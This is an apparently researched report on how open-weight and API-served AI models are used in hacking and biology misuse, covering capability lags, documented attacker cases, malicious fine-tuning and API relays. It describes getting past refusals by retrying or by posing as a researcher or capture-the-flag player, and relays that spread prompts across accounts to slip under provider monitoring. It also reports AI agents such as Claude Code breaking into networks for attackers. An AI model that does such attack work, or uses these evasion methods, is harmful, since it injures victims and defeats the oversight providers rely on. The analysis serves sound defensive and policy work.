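Neither model completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in 12 attempts each. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't plant a way in. A week before publishing the Kimi K3.1 Pro results, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved it in every run they completed. So open-weight models had caught up with June's closed models, but newer closed models could already break into better-protected networks.

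Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to Martin. An attacker would also have to pay for the failures. If a failed run on Doing Life costs as much as a successful one, three successes in ten attempts would cost about $140 per success, which is still far less than a skilled person would charge for several hours' work.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. This doesn't conflict with AISI's results, because AISI's ranges didn't test exploit writing separately, and a model can get a long way through a poorly protected network by using known flaws and stolen passwords. It is unclear how long the reduction would survive further training, given how easily people have reversed similar changes to other models.

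Epoch AI has put a different open-weight model, GLM-5.3, further behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an Epoch index that measures only hacking ability to place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the result in *The Epoch Brief* in October, the day before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro.

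| Open-weight model | Tester and test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, several hacking benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, Epoch AI's hacking index | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
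| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, newer ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4.5 months |

The lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the time from the release of Mythos 5 to October, when Moonshot began serving Kimi. Moonshot released the weights in November, so the lag was closer to five months for an attacker who needs them.

AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July. The models people can download are still getting more dangerous, because they are improving along with the closed ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. Adding the gap of four to seven months to December 2026 gives April to July 2027, which fits that forecast.

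### Attacks on a real browser

Tests on simulated networks leave some doubt about whether a model could attack software that people actually use. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox. The fix for a Firefox security flaw can become public before users receive the update. During this patch gap, an attacker may be able to work out the flaw from the fix and attack people who still have the old version.

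In a controlled test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A victim would have had to click only once. According to the same source, over 200 million people use Firefox.

This result is worrying because the flaws were real and the model did work that normally takes a specialist. It also makes Kimi K3's failure on ExploitBench in July less reassuring. Together, the two tests suggest that an open-weight model could write serious browser exploits within a few months of another one failing to. They don't show that GLM-5.3 is the better model, because they used different browsers and probably different budgets.

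The attacks relied on flaws that someone else had already found, so Firefox's developers could make them much harder by getting updates to users sooner after a fix becomes public. Faster updates would not help against a model that finds unknown flaws by itself.

### Ability is only useful if the model cooperates

Most of these comparisons don't fully account for the safeguards on API-served models. AISI and CAISI tested the leading American models with many of those safeguards switched off. CAISI, for example, tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their classifiers, and the public can't normally use those versions. This is the right way to measure a model's capability, but it overstates what an attacker can get from the model through an API.

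Getting the open-weight models to attempt the tasks took much less work. AISI found that V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but retrying a few times was enough to get past these refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious questions that CAISI asked it, but it never refused ExploitBench tasks, which involve writing an exploit with no stated plan to harm anyone. AISI reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of its tasks.

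So an attacker would find GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 similarly capable, but Opus 4.6 harder to misuse. Safeguards on closed models also fail, so the open-weight model's advantage depends on how much time and money those safeguards add to an attack. For an attacker who can't get past them, the open-weight model may not lag in practice, and may even be more useful.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to prevent terrorist use of technology, measured cooperation more broadly in a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026. Its researchers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 23 open-weight models and four closed ones. Third parties had removed the safeguards from two of the open-weight models.

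The researchers wrote each request for help with terrorism in three versions, in which the user stated a harmful purpose, gave no purpose, or claimed to be a researcher. Each model got one chance to answer, with no follow-up questions or jailbreaks. To judge whether an answer gave real uplift, the researchers used software to run equivalent web searches and compared the results with the answer.

About a third of the responses gave meaningful help beyond what the searches found. The models refused outright in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they warned that the request was dangerous but answered anyway. Counting those warnings as refusals would have made the models look much safer than they were. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those about avoiding detection or planning with AI agents.

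Models complied with 17% of requests when the user admitted wanting to cause harm and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research. This is a serious weakness because users can easily lie about their purpose.

Among models with their safeguards in place, having open weights didn't predict a poor result. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest in the pilot, followed closely by a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax. The two models stripped of their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests. An open-weight model's good score is therefore evidence about the safety of the original version, but very little evidence about what people can get from a stripped one.

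The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation has identified, and it tested four closed models, which is too few to say much about closed models in general. Because the researchers accepted the first answer, they probably underestimated what a persistent person could get. The results also mix very large models with some that have only 7 billion parameters, and these smaller models may be willing to help but give bad advice.

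### What happened when OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

Removing an open-weight model's safeguards makes it comply with harmful requests but doesn't give it new capabilities. A well-funded attacker could go further and train the model to be better at causing harm. OpenAI tested this in 2025, before it released gpt-oss.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to success. The model could browse the web while it worked. For hacking, they had it practise capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

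The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. gpt-oss might have slightly increased what open-weight models could do in biology, but it didn't advance much beyond them. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing it would do limited additional harm.

Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a biology test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and that DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored about the same. The best models were within five points of the researchers' estimate for human experts. So the case for releasing gpt-oss depended mostly on the judgments that o3 wasn't very dangerous and that people could already download models nearly as good.

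The result is from 2025 and compares one model with others available at the time. Since then, Moonshot has released Kimi K2 Thinking, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek has released V4-Pro, and Z.ai has released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, but several of this year's models are much stronger.

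A new model could be no more capable than today's best open-weight models and still be far more capable than gpt-oss was. AISI didn't retrain the models in its July study, so the hacking scores it reported are not a worst case in the sense that OpenAI's were.

### Biology in a real laboratory

A test score can't show whether a model would help a person make something. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested this directly with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

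This trial is better evidence about uplift than any benchmark score because it measured what people managed to do. Its results make it less likely that mid-2025 models could turn an ordinary person into a competent laboratory worker. But a trial of this size can miss a moderate effect. With two groups of about 75 people, if half of one group succeeds, the other group's success rate would have to be about 16 percentage points higher before most researchers would call the difference significant.

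The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have some training. A model could help trained biologists more, because they may know which questions to ask and be able to spot wrong answers, or less, because they already know most of the information it would provide. The models in the trial are now more than a year old.

Newer evidence on open-weight models mostly concerns how readily they comply with harmful requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded only compliance and the amount of relevant detail, not correctness, so a confident but wrong answer could have counted as dangerous.

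Thinking Machines compared Inkling only with existing open-weight models, so its tests don't show how much uplift those models already give.

There is some reason to expect the risk to grow. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Four months later, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. That doesn't mean GLM-5.2 matched it at biology, and Anthropic's inability to rule out such help doesn't mean it found that Opus 4.6 would provide it. But if open-weight models follow closed ones in biology as they have in hacking, developers of open-weight models will soon face the same uncertainty.

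### Why a high score may not mean much help

In 2025, the best models scored within a few points of human experts on questions about laboratory work, yet access to models from the same period made no significant difference to novices in a laboratory. These results can both be right, because a test question already identifies the problem and describes it clearly. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which step went wrong, and so can't describe the mistake to the model. Even if the model gives a good answer, the novice still has to recognise it as good and carry it out by hand.

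Scores can also be too high because a model has seen similar questions during training. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But when CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a private software test that it couldn't have seen, it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6. Estimates of the lag based on public benchmarks chosen by the developer may therefore be too short.

Other errors make models look safer than they are. Testers may not give a model enough time or the right tools, while an attacker can keep trying for months. Zhang quotes the machine learning researcher David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". This matters more for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw them if the tests missed something.

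Hacking scores probably reflect real danger more closely than biology scores do. On a cyber range, the model carries out the attack itself, so the person using it needs less skill. The main things missing from the test are defenders and, on most of AISI's ranges, the work of getting into the network. In biology, someone still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. A four-month lag should therefore worry defenders more on a hacking test than on a biology exam.

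## Which models do attackers use in practice?

In most documented cases, attackers used a model running on someone else's servers. Many chose API-served models such as Claude and Gemini, and some who chose an open-weight model still reached it through an API. Investigators have found few attackers running models on their own hardware, but this misuse is also the hardest to find.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

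*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious hacking. It summarised what each account had done with Claude and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The median account had used Claude for 16 techniques.

About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware. Far fewer used it inside a victim's network. Only 54 got help with lateral movement (spreading from one compromised machine to others). Many of these people risked a ban by using Claude, even though they could probably have done the same work with open-weight models, which can also write code.

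Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the threat the person posed, how much Claude contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues think attackers are moving on to more dangerous work. For example, cases of Claude helping to list a network's user accounts, which attackers normally need only after breaking in, rose by 8.9%. Cases of Claude helping to build tools such as malware fell by 12%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. Improvements to Claude during the year are another possible cause. The risk score counts the model's contribution, so the same request from the same person could have scored higher with a newer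 model.

The sample can't show how many attackers use Claude or whether that number is growing, although Guru and colleagues say it is. They included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favours heavy users, and left out others that Anthropic banned in the same period. The sample also can't show how many attackers preferred other models, because everyone in it used Claude.

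### A spy campaign run with Claude

One group got the maximum score of 100. Anthropic calls it GTG-1002 and first described it in November 2025. According to CryptoSlate's *How Anthropic stopped AI agents working for Chinese state-sponsored spy campaign*, the group had Chinese state backing and targeted 30 organizations, including banks, technology companies and government agencies.

The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary security-testing tools. According to Guru and colleagues, Claude Code then carried out many stages of the attack itself, deciding what to do next. It looked for weaknesses, exploited them, moved through networks and collected data. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries before Anthropic stopped it.

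A state-backed group could presumably have afforded to run an open-weight model on its own machines. It most likely chose Claude because the open-weight models of 2025 were worse at long tasks of this kind. Because the group used Claude, Anthropic was able to shut the operation down and publish an account of its methods, but Anthropic's monitoring didn't stop the group from getting into some of its targets first.

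### What Google has seen

Google's Threat Intelligence Group investigates break-ins and analyses malware, so its evidence isn't limited to misuse of Google's own model. The May edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that state-backed groups and criminals were still using commercial models. They mostly used them for the same things as other users, such as research and debugging. Some worked on a larger scale, including a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked.

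Refusals didn't always deter such groups. Google's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a Chinese group that returned to Gemini several days a week for help with its code, even though Gemini refused to build the prohibited tools it asked for. An attacker can tolerate some refusals if most of the work is ordinary programming. Other attackers changed their story after a refusal. The November 2025 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes one who asked Gemini how to exploit a compromised system, was refused, and then got help by claiming to be playing a capture-the-flag game.

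Through monitoring, Google also got information that it could not have got if the attackers had run a model on their own hardware. An Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained an encryption key and the address of the group's control server. Google used these details to disrupt the group's campaign.

It's unclear which type of model criminals used in the most serious case in Google's May report. They were planning a mass attack with a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. This one let anyone with a valid password skip the second login step in a popular administration tool. Google Threat Intelligence Group is highly confident that the criminals used AI to find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the code was full of textbook-style explanations and included an invented severity score. It doesn't believe they used Gemini,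 but many models write code in this style, so the criminals could have used another company's API or an open-weight model.

### Open-weight models on other people's servers

The best-known case involving an open-weight model is PROMPTSTEAL, malware that Google found in June 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group attributes it to APT28, a Russian government-backed hacking group that used it against Ukraine. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model during a real operation.

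PROMPTSTEAL posed as an image generator. In the background, it prompted Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, for Windows commands to collect information about the computer and copy the user's documents. It ran whatever commands the model returned and sent the results to the attackers. Most malware has its commands built in, where antivirus software can look for them, but PROMPTSTEAL got these commands from the model while it was running.

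The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's API, probably with stolen access tokens. So although the weights were public, the host could still have noticed the requests and cut them off. APT28 could have avoided this risk by running the model on its own server and having the malware contact that. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single gaming graphics card. The group may have preferred Hugging Face because a connection to a well-known website attracts less suspicion.

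The model's safeguards probably mattered little here. Neither of the two prompts Google published mentions theft or identifies the computer's owner, and a system administrator might ask for similar commands. Google makes the same point about another malware family, which prompts Gemini for short pieces of ordinary-looking code and assembles them into something harmful. For attacks like these, an open-weight model has little advantage over an API-served one that refuses openly malicious requests.

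The advantage was clearer in a case from July 2026. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, obtained the files of a Chinese-speaking hacker who used a DeepSeek model to choose targets and attack them. The hacker sent requests to DeepSeek's own API instead of running the published weights privately.

The hacker had also set up Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, through a middleman that made the requests harder to trace. The Claude Code history contained little except connection tests. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its policies, and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Unit 42's Andy Piazza, who thinks the hacker was trying out the products on the market to find a favourite.

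Unit 42 concludes that the attacker probably settled on DeepSeek because it was the most permissive. If so, OpenAI's safeguards did drive the attacker away, but to a less strict API rather than to private hardware.

### A "self-hosted" AI that ran on Gemini

Criminals also sell AI tools to each other on underground forums. One toolkit was advertised as a "bespoke, privacy preserving" and "self-hosted" AI for writing malware and phishing messages. But Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Google then disabled the accounts and projects behind it.

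The advertisement shows that the seller thought criminals wanted a model no outside company could monitor. But the seller apparently found it easier or better to use commercial models and lie about it. Google concludes more generally that attackers struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature ones instead. Customers who believed the advertisement may have been less careful about what they typed, even though their prompts were going to the companies they hoped to avoid.

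Google's finding covers only one toolkit, which Google was especially likely to catch because it used Gemini. A rival product that actually ran on private hardware would not appear in Google's logs. Attackers can also avoid commercial APIs by downloading a model rather than developing one, though the models they could download in February 2026 were weaker than those released since. The finding is therefore good evidence of what one seller did last winter, but weaker evidence of what sellers do now.

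Newer open-weight models may change which models attackers prefer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. Still, attackers who used to put up with refusals to get a better model have less reason to do so when an open-weight model is nearly as good.

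### The first signs of local use

The clearest recent sign of attackers using local models is in the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of November 2026. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attacker's server that Google found open to the internet. It held stolen data and a system of AI agents connected to several leading models and local ones.

The system used security patches to find flaws in popular web applications, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox in Lee's test, then wrote and ran exploits. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws without a human involved. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, and the attacker seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

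It isn't clear how much of this work the local models did. According to one comment, the API keys were for automatic exploitation, which suggests that hosted models did at least part of the hardest task. The attacker may have used local models for simpler tasks, to save money, or for requests that the hosted models refused.

Other attackers have had access to both types of model. Rafati's *CyberStrikeAI* describes a Russian-speaking attacker who broke into more than 600 network security devices in 55 countries in January and February 2026, using a freely available tool that can call both Claude and DeepSeek. Such a tool lets an attacker switch models when one refuses a request or a provider closes an account, so classifying attackers as users of either open-weight or API-served models makes less and less sense.

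### Why the record is lopsided

Several API providers publish the misuse they find in their own logs, but nobody does this for models run on private hardware, so published cases can overstate the share of attackers who use APIs. Suppose 100 attackers use APIs and another 100 run models privately. If providers catch and describe 30 of the API users, and investigators come across 3 of the private ones, the public record will contain ten API cases for every private one, even though both routes are equally common.

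Nobody knows the real detection rates, so nobody can use them to adjust the number of recorded cases. Skill makes the problem worse, because a careful attacker is more likely to avoid an API and less likely to make the mistakes that lead to discovery.

Companies also choose what to publish. A provider that reports catching spies shows that its monitoring works, and may also persuade customers and governments that open-weight competitors are dangerous. But it also admits that attackers found its product useful, and a provider that rarely looks for misuse has little to report. DeepSeek could presumably have learned a good deal from the hacker whose files Unit 42 found, but the public heard about the case from Unit 42.

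| Case | Model | Who ran the model | How investigators learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spy campaign, 2025 | Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic's own investigation |
| PROMPTSTEAL, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder | A host, through Hugging Face's API | Analysis of the malware |
| "Self-hosted" toolkit, 2026 | Several commercial products, including Gemini | Their providers | Google's investigation |
| Two-factor login exploit, 2026 | Unknown, probably not Gemini | Unknown | Analysis of the exploit |
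| Chinese-speaking hacker, 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | The hacker's exposed server |
| Automated exploit system, 2026 | Several leading and local models | Providers, and probably the attacker | The attacker's exposed server |

### Evidence that doesn't come from providers

Exposed servers are the best check so far, because an attacker can leave a server open whichever model they use. The Chinese-speaking hacker's files became public because the AI agent, when asked to share some of them, started a file server in the wrong folder. Unit 42 could then read the hacker's settings, keys and session logs. If the hacker had relied on a private model, Unit 42 would probably have seen that in the settings.

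VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes a larger case that came to light in the same way in October 2026. VULONE, a small security firm, found that one operator had used AI agents in 66 operations against governments and companies. The agents consumed an estimated 36.7 billion tokens through a single gateway key, and the operator paid for them through a collection of subscription accounts. At the rates in AISI's hacking tests, that many tokens would have cost about $17,000 with GLM-5.2 or $31,000 with Claude Opus 4.6.

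According to VULONE, the billing and identity records for those AI accounts are the best way to identify the operator. The operator bought access despite this risk, perhaps because processing billions of tokens locally would have taken too much equipment.

Two of three attackers whose servers investigators could examine relied on models behind an API, and the third used both hosted and local models. None of the three cases depended on a provider's logs, so they are better evidence of a preference for hosted models than Anthropic's 832 accounts. But three cases is a very small sample, and all three attackers were careless enough to leave a server open.

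Malware can also reveal which model an attacker chose, because it may contain the model's name, the prompts and an API key. Google used such details to identify Qwen in PROMPTSTEAL and Gemini in PROMPTSPY, a program that controls victims' Android phones. But malware samples overrepresent API use, because a program that has to run unnoticed on a victim's phone or laptop can't carry gigabytes of weights and has to contact a model elsewhere. The people who wrote the malware may still have used a local model for their own coding.

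Computers that police seize would fill some of this gap. A suspect's hard drive could contain downloaded weights, saved conversations and receipts for rented processors, and police usually arrest people for reasons unrelated to the model they used. A count across many such cases would be more useful than another report from a single provider. The count would need to include cases where police found no AI use in order to show how common each kind of use is.

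Forum posts are easier to collect but less reliable. They show what attackers ask for, what they pay and which products disappoint them. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which follows English- and Russian-language forums, found that almost every notable AI tool on sale in 2025 was advertised as helping with phishing. But sellers lie, as the "self-hosted" toolkit shows, so investigators need to test a product or trace its traffic to know which model it runs on.

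### What attackers choose and how much harm they do

The evidence suggests that through 2025 and much of 2026, many capable attackers, including some with state backing, chose hosted models when they could have downloaded weights. They seem to have cared more about quality and convenience than about privacy, and at least one changed models because of refusals. The evidence doesn't show that private use is rare.

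It shows even less about which type of model does more harm. Guru and colleagues scored accounts by how worrying their activity was, and they say the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Someone who writes malware but never uses it can still get a high score.

Attackers can also use AI in a campaign without the AI causing the damage. Unit 42 writes that AI dramatically increased the speed and scale of the Chinese-speaking hacker's campaigns. Yet every break-in that DeepSeek attempted on its own failed because the targets' settings happened to block it. The hacker did the confirmed damage by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 machines. It would be a mistake to count that damage as harm from an open-weight model, although DeepSeek could have caused harm if the targets had been slightly weaker.

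VULONE's operator did much better, gaining some access in 48 of the 66 operations. VULONE found no sign of state sponsorship. This fits Anthropic's warning, reported by MSSP Alert after the 2025 spy campaign, that groups with less experience and money might now manage large attacks. But access doesn't necessarily lead to damage, and nobody has shown how many of the 48 could have succeeded with ordinary automated tools.

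Internet-wide totals don't show which models attackers use either. According to Markovic, Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of 8 in 2025. AI probably contributed to the increase, but the count doesn't separate exploits by the model that helped write them, and defenders are also using AI to look for flaws.

The number of attackers on each route also doesn't show how dangerous the route is. A thousand people who use an API to polish phishing emails may do less damage than one group with an unmonitored model and a good exploit. Most published cases involve hacking, so they provide very little evidence about fraud or biological weapons. If API providers get better at keeping attackers out, some attackers will move to private hardware, and the public record would show less misuse even if the harm stayed the same.

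## How do resellers and stolen accounts hide the real user from the provider?

When someone buys AI access from a reseller, the provider still receives every prompt, but through the reseller's account or the account of someone whose key was stolen. It can refuse dangerous requests as usual, but has much more trouble identifying the sender, keeping them off the service, or noticing that a series of innocent-looking requests belongs to one plan.

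### Three kinds of intermediary

Lawful aggregators such as OpenRouter forward requests with the provider's agreement and normally charge standard rates. Relays, which Chinese developers call transfer stations, pool many accounts and resell access to them against the provider's terms. Sellers of stolen access use other people's accounts or keys, and the owners get the bill.

| | Lawful aggregator | Relay | Seller of stolen access |
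|---|---|---|---|
| Has the provider's permission | Yes | No | No |
| Account the provider sees | The aggregator's, or the customer's own | One of many that the relay controls | The victim's |
| Who can connect a request to the buyer | The aggregator | The relay | The seller |
| Who bears the cost of cheap access | Nobody, since customers pay standard rates | Often the provider, through free credit and flat-price plans | The victim |

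Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, distinguish lawful services from relays partly by what the services disclose, such as where they send requests and which company is responsible. Of the 17 relays the researchers identified, 15 were run by individuals who gave no transparent information about themselves, and four had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing.

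A relay can't be identified by its software alone. Eleven of the 17 relays ran on open-source gateway programs, most of them from one family. Willison (2026) notes that these are legitimate products for spreading requests across several accounts.

Some relays also resell stolen access. Unit 42 reasons that nobody can buy tokens at full price and resell them at a discount for a profit, so many relay operators turn to stolen credentials. Operators can get cheap tokens in other ways, though, and nobody has measured how much of the supply is stolen. A relay's customers usually can't tell whose account their requests run on.

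### One request, there and back

Suppose a programmer in Shanghai, where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude, buys credit from a relay and asks Claude to fix a bug. The programmer's software sends the prompt to the relay with a key the relay issued. Encryption protects the prompt only as far as the relay, which decrypts it and sends it on over a second connection, as Wu, Zhao and colleagues explain in *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026).

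The relay deducts the cost from the programmer's balance, picks one of its own accounts and attaches that account's key to the request. Anthropic receives the prompt, that account's details and the network address of the relay's server. Claude's answer or refusal goes back to the relay, which can read, store or change it before the programmer sees it.

Anthropic therefore sees the request but can't tell who made it. The programmer can't tell which account carried the request, or even which model replied. Only the relay's operator can link the programmer to the account, and sometimes even the operator can't, because small resellers buy access wholesale from relays and sell it to their own customers.

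The owner of a stolen key can see the bill and perhaps some usage records, but doesn't know who is using the key. If the key belongs to a cloud account, the cloud company may hold the logs, as AWS does for Claude on Bedrock, so the model's developer sees even less.

Prompts sent through a reseller or a stolen account can still identify someone. Coding agents send parts of the user's files with their requests, and those files may contain a company's name or a server's address. A script that an Iranian group gave Gemini contained such details, and a middleman would not have hidden them.

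### Which safeguards still work

The model should refuse a request for help making a weapon whether it comes through a relay or directly from a customer, because the model receives the same words either way. Classifiers also still check each prompt and answer.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, describes a criminal hacking tool that runs on stolen keys, and writes that this setup "sidesteps the provider's safety training". A stolen key can't do that by itself, so if the tool gets past refusals, it probably uses prompts that would work just as well from a paid account.

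A relay can rewrite a prompt before passing it to the provider, so an operator who wanted to attract criminals could add wording that makes refusals less likely. A stolen account may also come with privileges, such as an exemption from OpenAI's logging or access to a restricted hacking model, which a thief could presumably use until someone noticed.

Bans work much less well against relays than against personal users. Someone banned from a personal account has to get another one, but a relay loses only one of its hundreds or thousands of accounts, and the customer who caused the ban may notice nothing. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (ChinaTalk, May 2026) reports that operators replace accounts before the provider flags them, and that suppliers can help set up a new relay within hours.

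Relays also weaken monitoring that looks for patterns across requests. Suppose a provider reviews any account that sends five suspicious prompts in a day. An attacker who sends 20 from one account will trigger a review. If a relay spreads the same 20 at random over 100 accounts, the chance that any account receives five of them is less than one in 5,000. Each account also carries other people's requests, so a reviewer who opened one would find a single odd prompt among many ordinary programming requests.

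Providers can look for the relay instead of the person. Anthropic's Clio system searches for patterns across accounts, and Qian notes that it once exposed a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends using network data to recognise traffic from gateways. If a provider works out that the 100 accounts belong together, it can add up the 20 suspicious prompts and ban all 100, but it still doesn't know which of the relay's customers sent them.

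Qian doubts that cross-account monitoring would catch a careful attacker who makes each request look innocent and spreads the stages of the attack over several accounts. This seems right, because the steps of a good attack plan may have little in common, unlike spam, which is easy to spot because it is repetitive.

### Claude at a tenth of the price

Relays commonly charge one yuan, about 14 US cents, for tokens that cost a dollar from the provider. Qian puts the usual discount at 70 to 90%, and some relays charge even less. Customers can pay through Alipay or WeChat, so they don't need a foreign bank card.

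The market has three layers: suppliers, relays and customers. The suppliers are merchants who register accounts in bulk, services that provide foreign phone numbers for sign-up, and programmers who study the provider's software for changes in its detection. The relays run the servers, collect payment and rotate the accounts. Their customers include individual programmers, companies, app developers and smaller resellers. Almost nobody runs the whole chain, so when a provider shuts down one relay, the suppliers and customers remain available to the next one.

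Chinese developers describe the relay business as "one fish, three meals", meaning that an operator earns from the same customer in three ways.

The simplest way resellers make money is by getting access cheaply and selling it at a markup. They collect free trial credit, buy other people's unused quota and abuse discounts meant for companies or universities. They also split flat-price subscriptions among several customers, since a heavy user can get far more from a $200 monthly plan than $200 would buy at the per-token rate. Some buy accounts opened with stolen bank cards, though Qian couldn't establish how common this is.

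Kirk (2026) reports in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that Google offers start-ups up to $350,000 in free credit and Anthropic up to $100,000. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login security. Okta recorded over 105,000 automated sign-up attempts at one AI video service in a month, from only 251 network addresses.

Operators can also cheat a customer who pays for Anthropic's best model by supplying a cheaper one under the same label or billing for tokens that nobody used. Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to relays and to the official APIs, and five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the provider did. At one relay where the researchers could check the balance, the charges included the surplus, so a low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill.

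The last source of income is the logs. A relay can keep every prompt and answer, and records of a strong model solving real programming problems are valuable for training other models. Several Chinese developers told Qian that the profit comes from these logs and that cheap access just attracts customers. That would explain prices that seem too low to cover costs, but nobody has verified that operators sell logs systematically. Collections of Claude's answers with no clear source circulate on Hugging Face.

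The relay market is mainly Chinese, but not all resellers depend on geographical restrictions. Pogorelec mentions one that sold access to one of Z.ai's open-weight GLM models at $0.053 per million input tokens, when the official API charged $1.12. The reseller's customers were probably paying to avoid the cost of running the model themselves.

### Most customers aren't attackers

Qian's customers are professors, students, hobbyists and technology workers who want a lower price or a better model than they can get locally. Willison, summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, lists similar motives and adds that some buyers collect data to train models. Unit 42, which investigates attacks, also says many users are developers looking for cheap access.

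Zhang and colleagues found relays in the code or methods of 187 academic papers, including 116 that had passed peer review. Most of the papers came from researchers in places such as China where the official services are restricted. The findings show that plenty of people use relays for ordinary purposes and see little reason to hide it. They can't show what share of all customers are scientists, because the study looked for relays in academic work.

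No one has published a count of malicious customers. Even if there are very few, ordinary customers help them by paying for the servers and accounts and by generating traffic that hides malicious use. Banning a relay also cuts off people using it for harmless purposes, such as homework help.

Qian argues that a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon could use the same methods a programmer uses to avoid a regional block. That is plausible, but Qian describes no such case. The terrorist would still have to get past the model's refusals and classifiers, which the programmer never runs into.

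### Million-dollar bills

The largest published thefts were reported by firms that companies call in after a break-in. One is Google's Mandiant, which contributed to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2, 2026). According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), thieves ran up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges to individual victims in a single day, and the total at some organisations reached $1 million before they cut off the thieves. The victims were in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region, and included banks, shops, and technology and transport companies.

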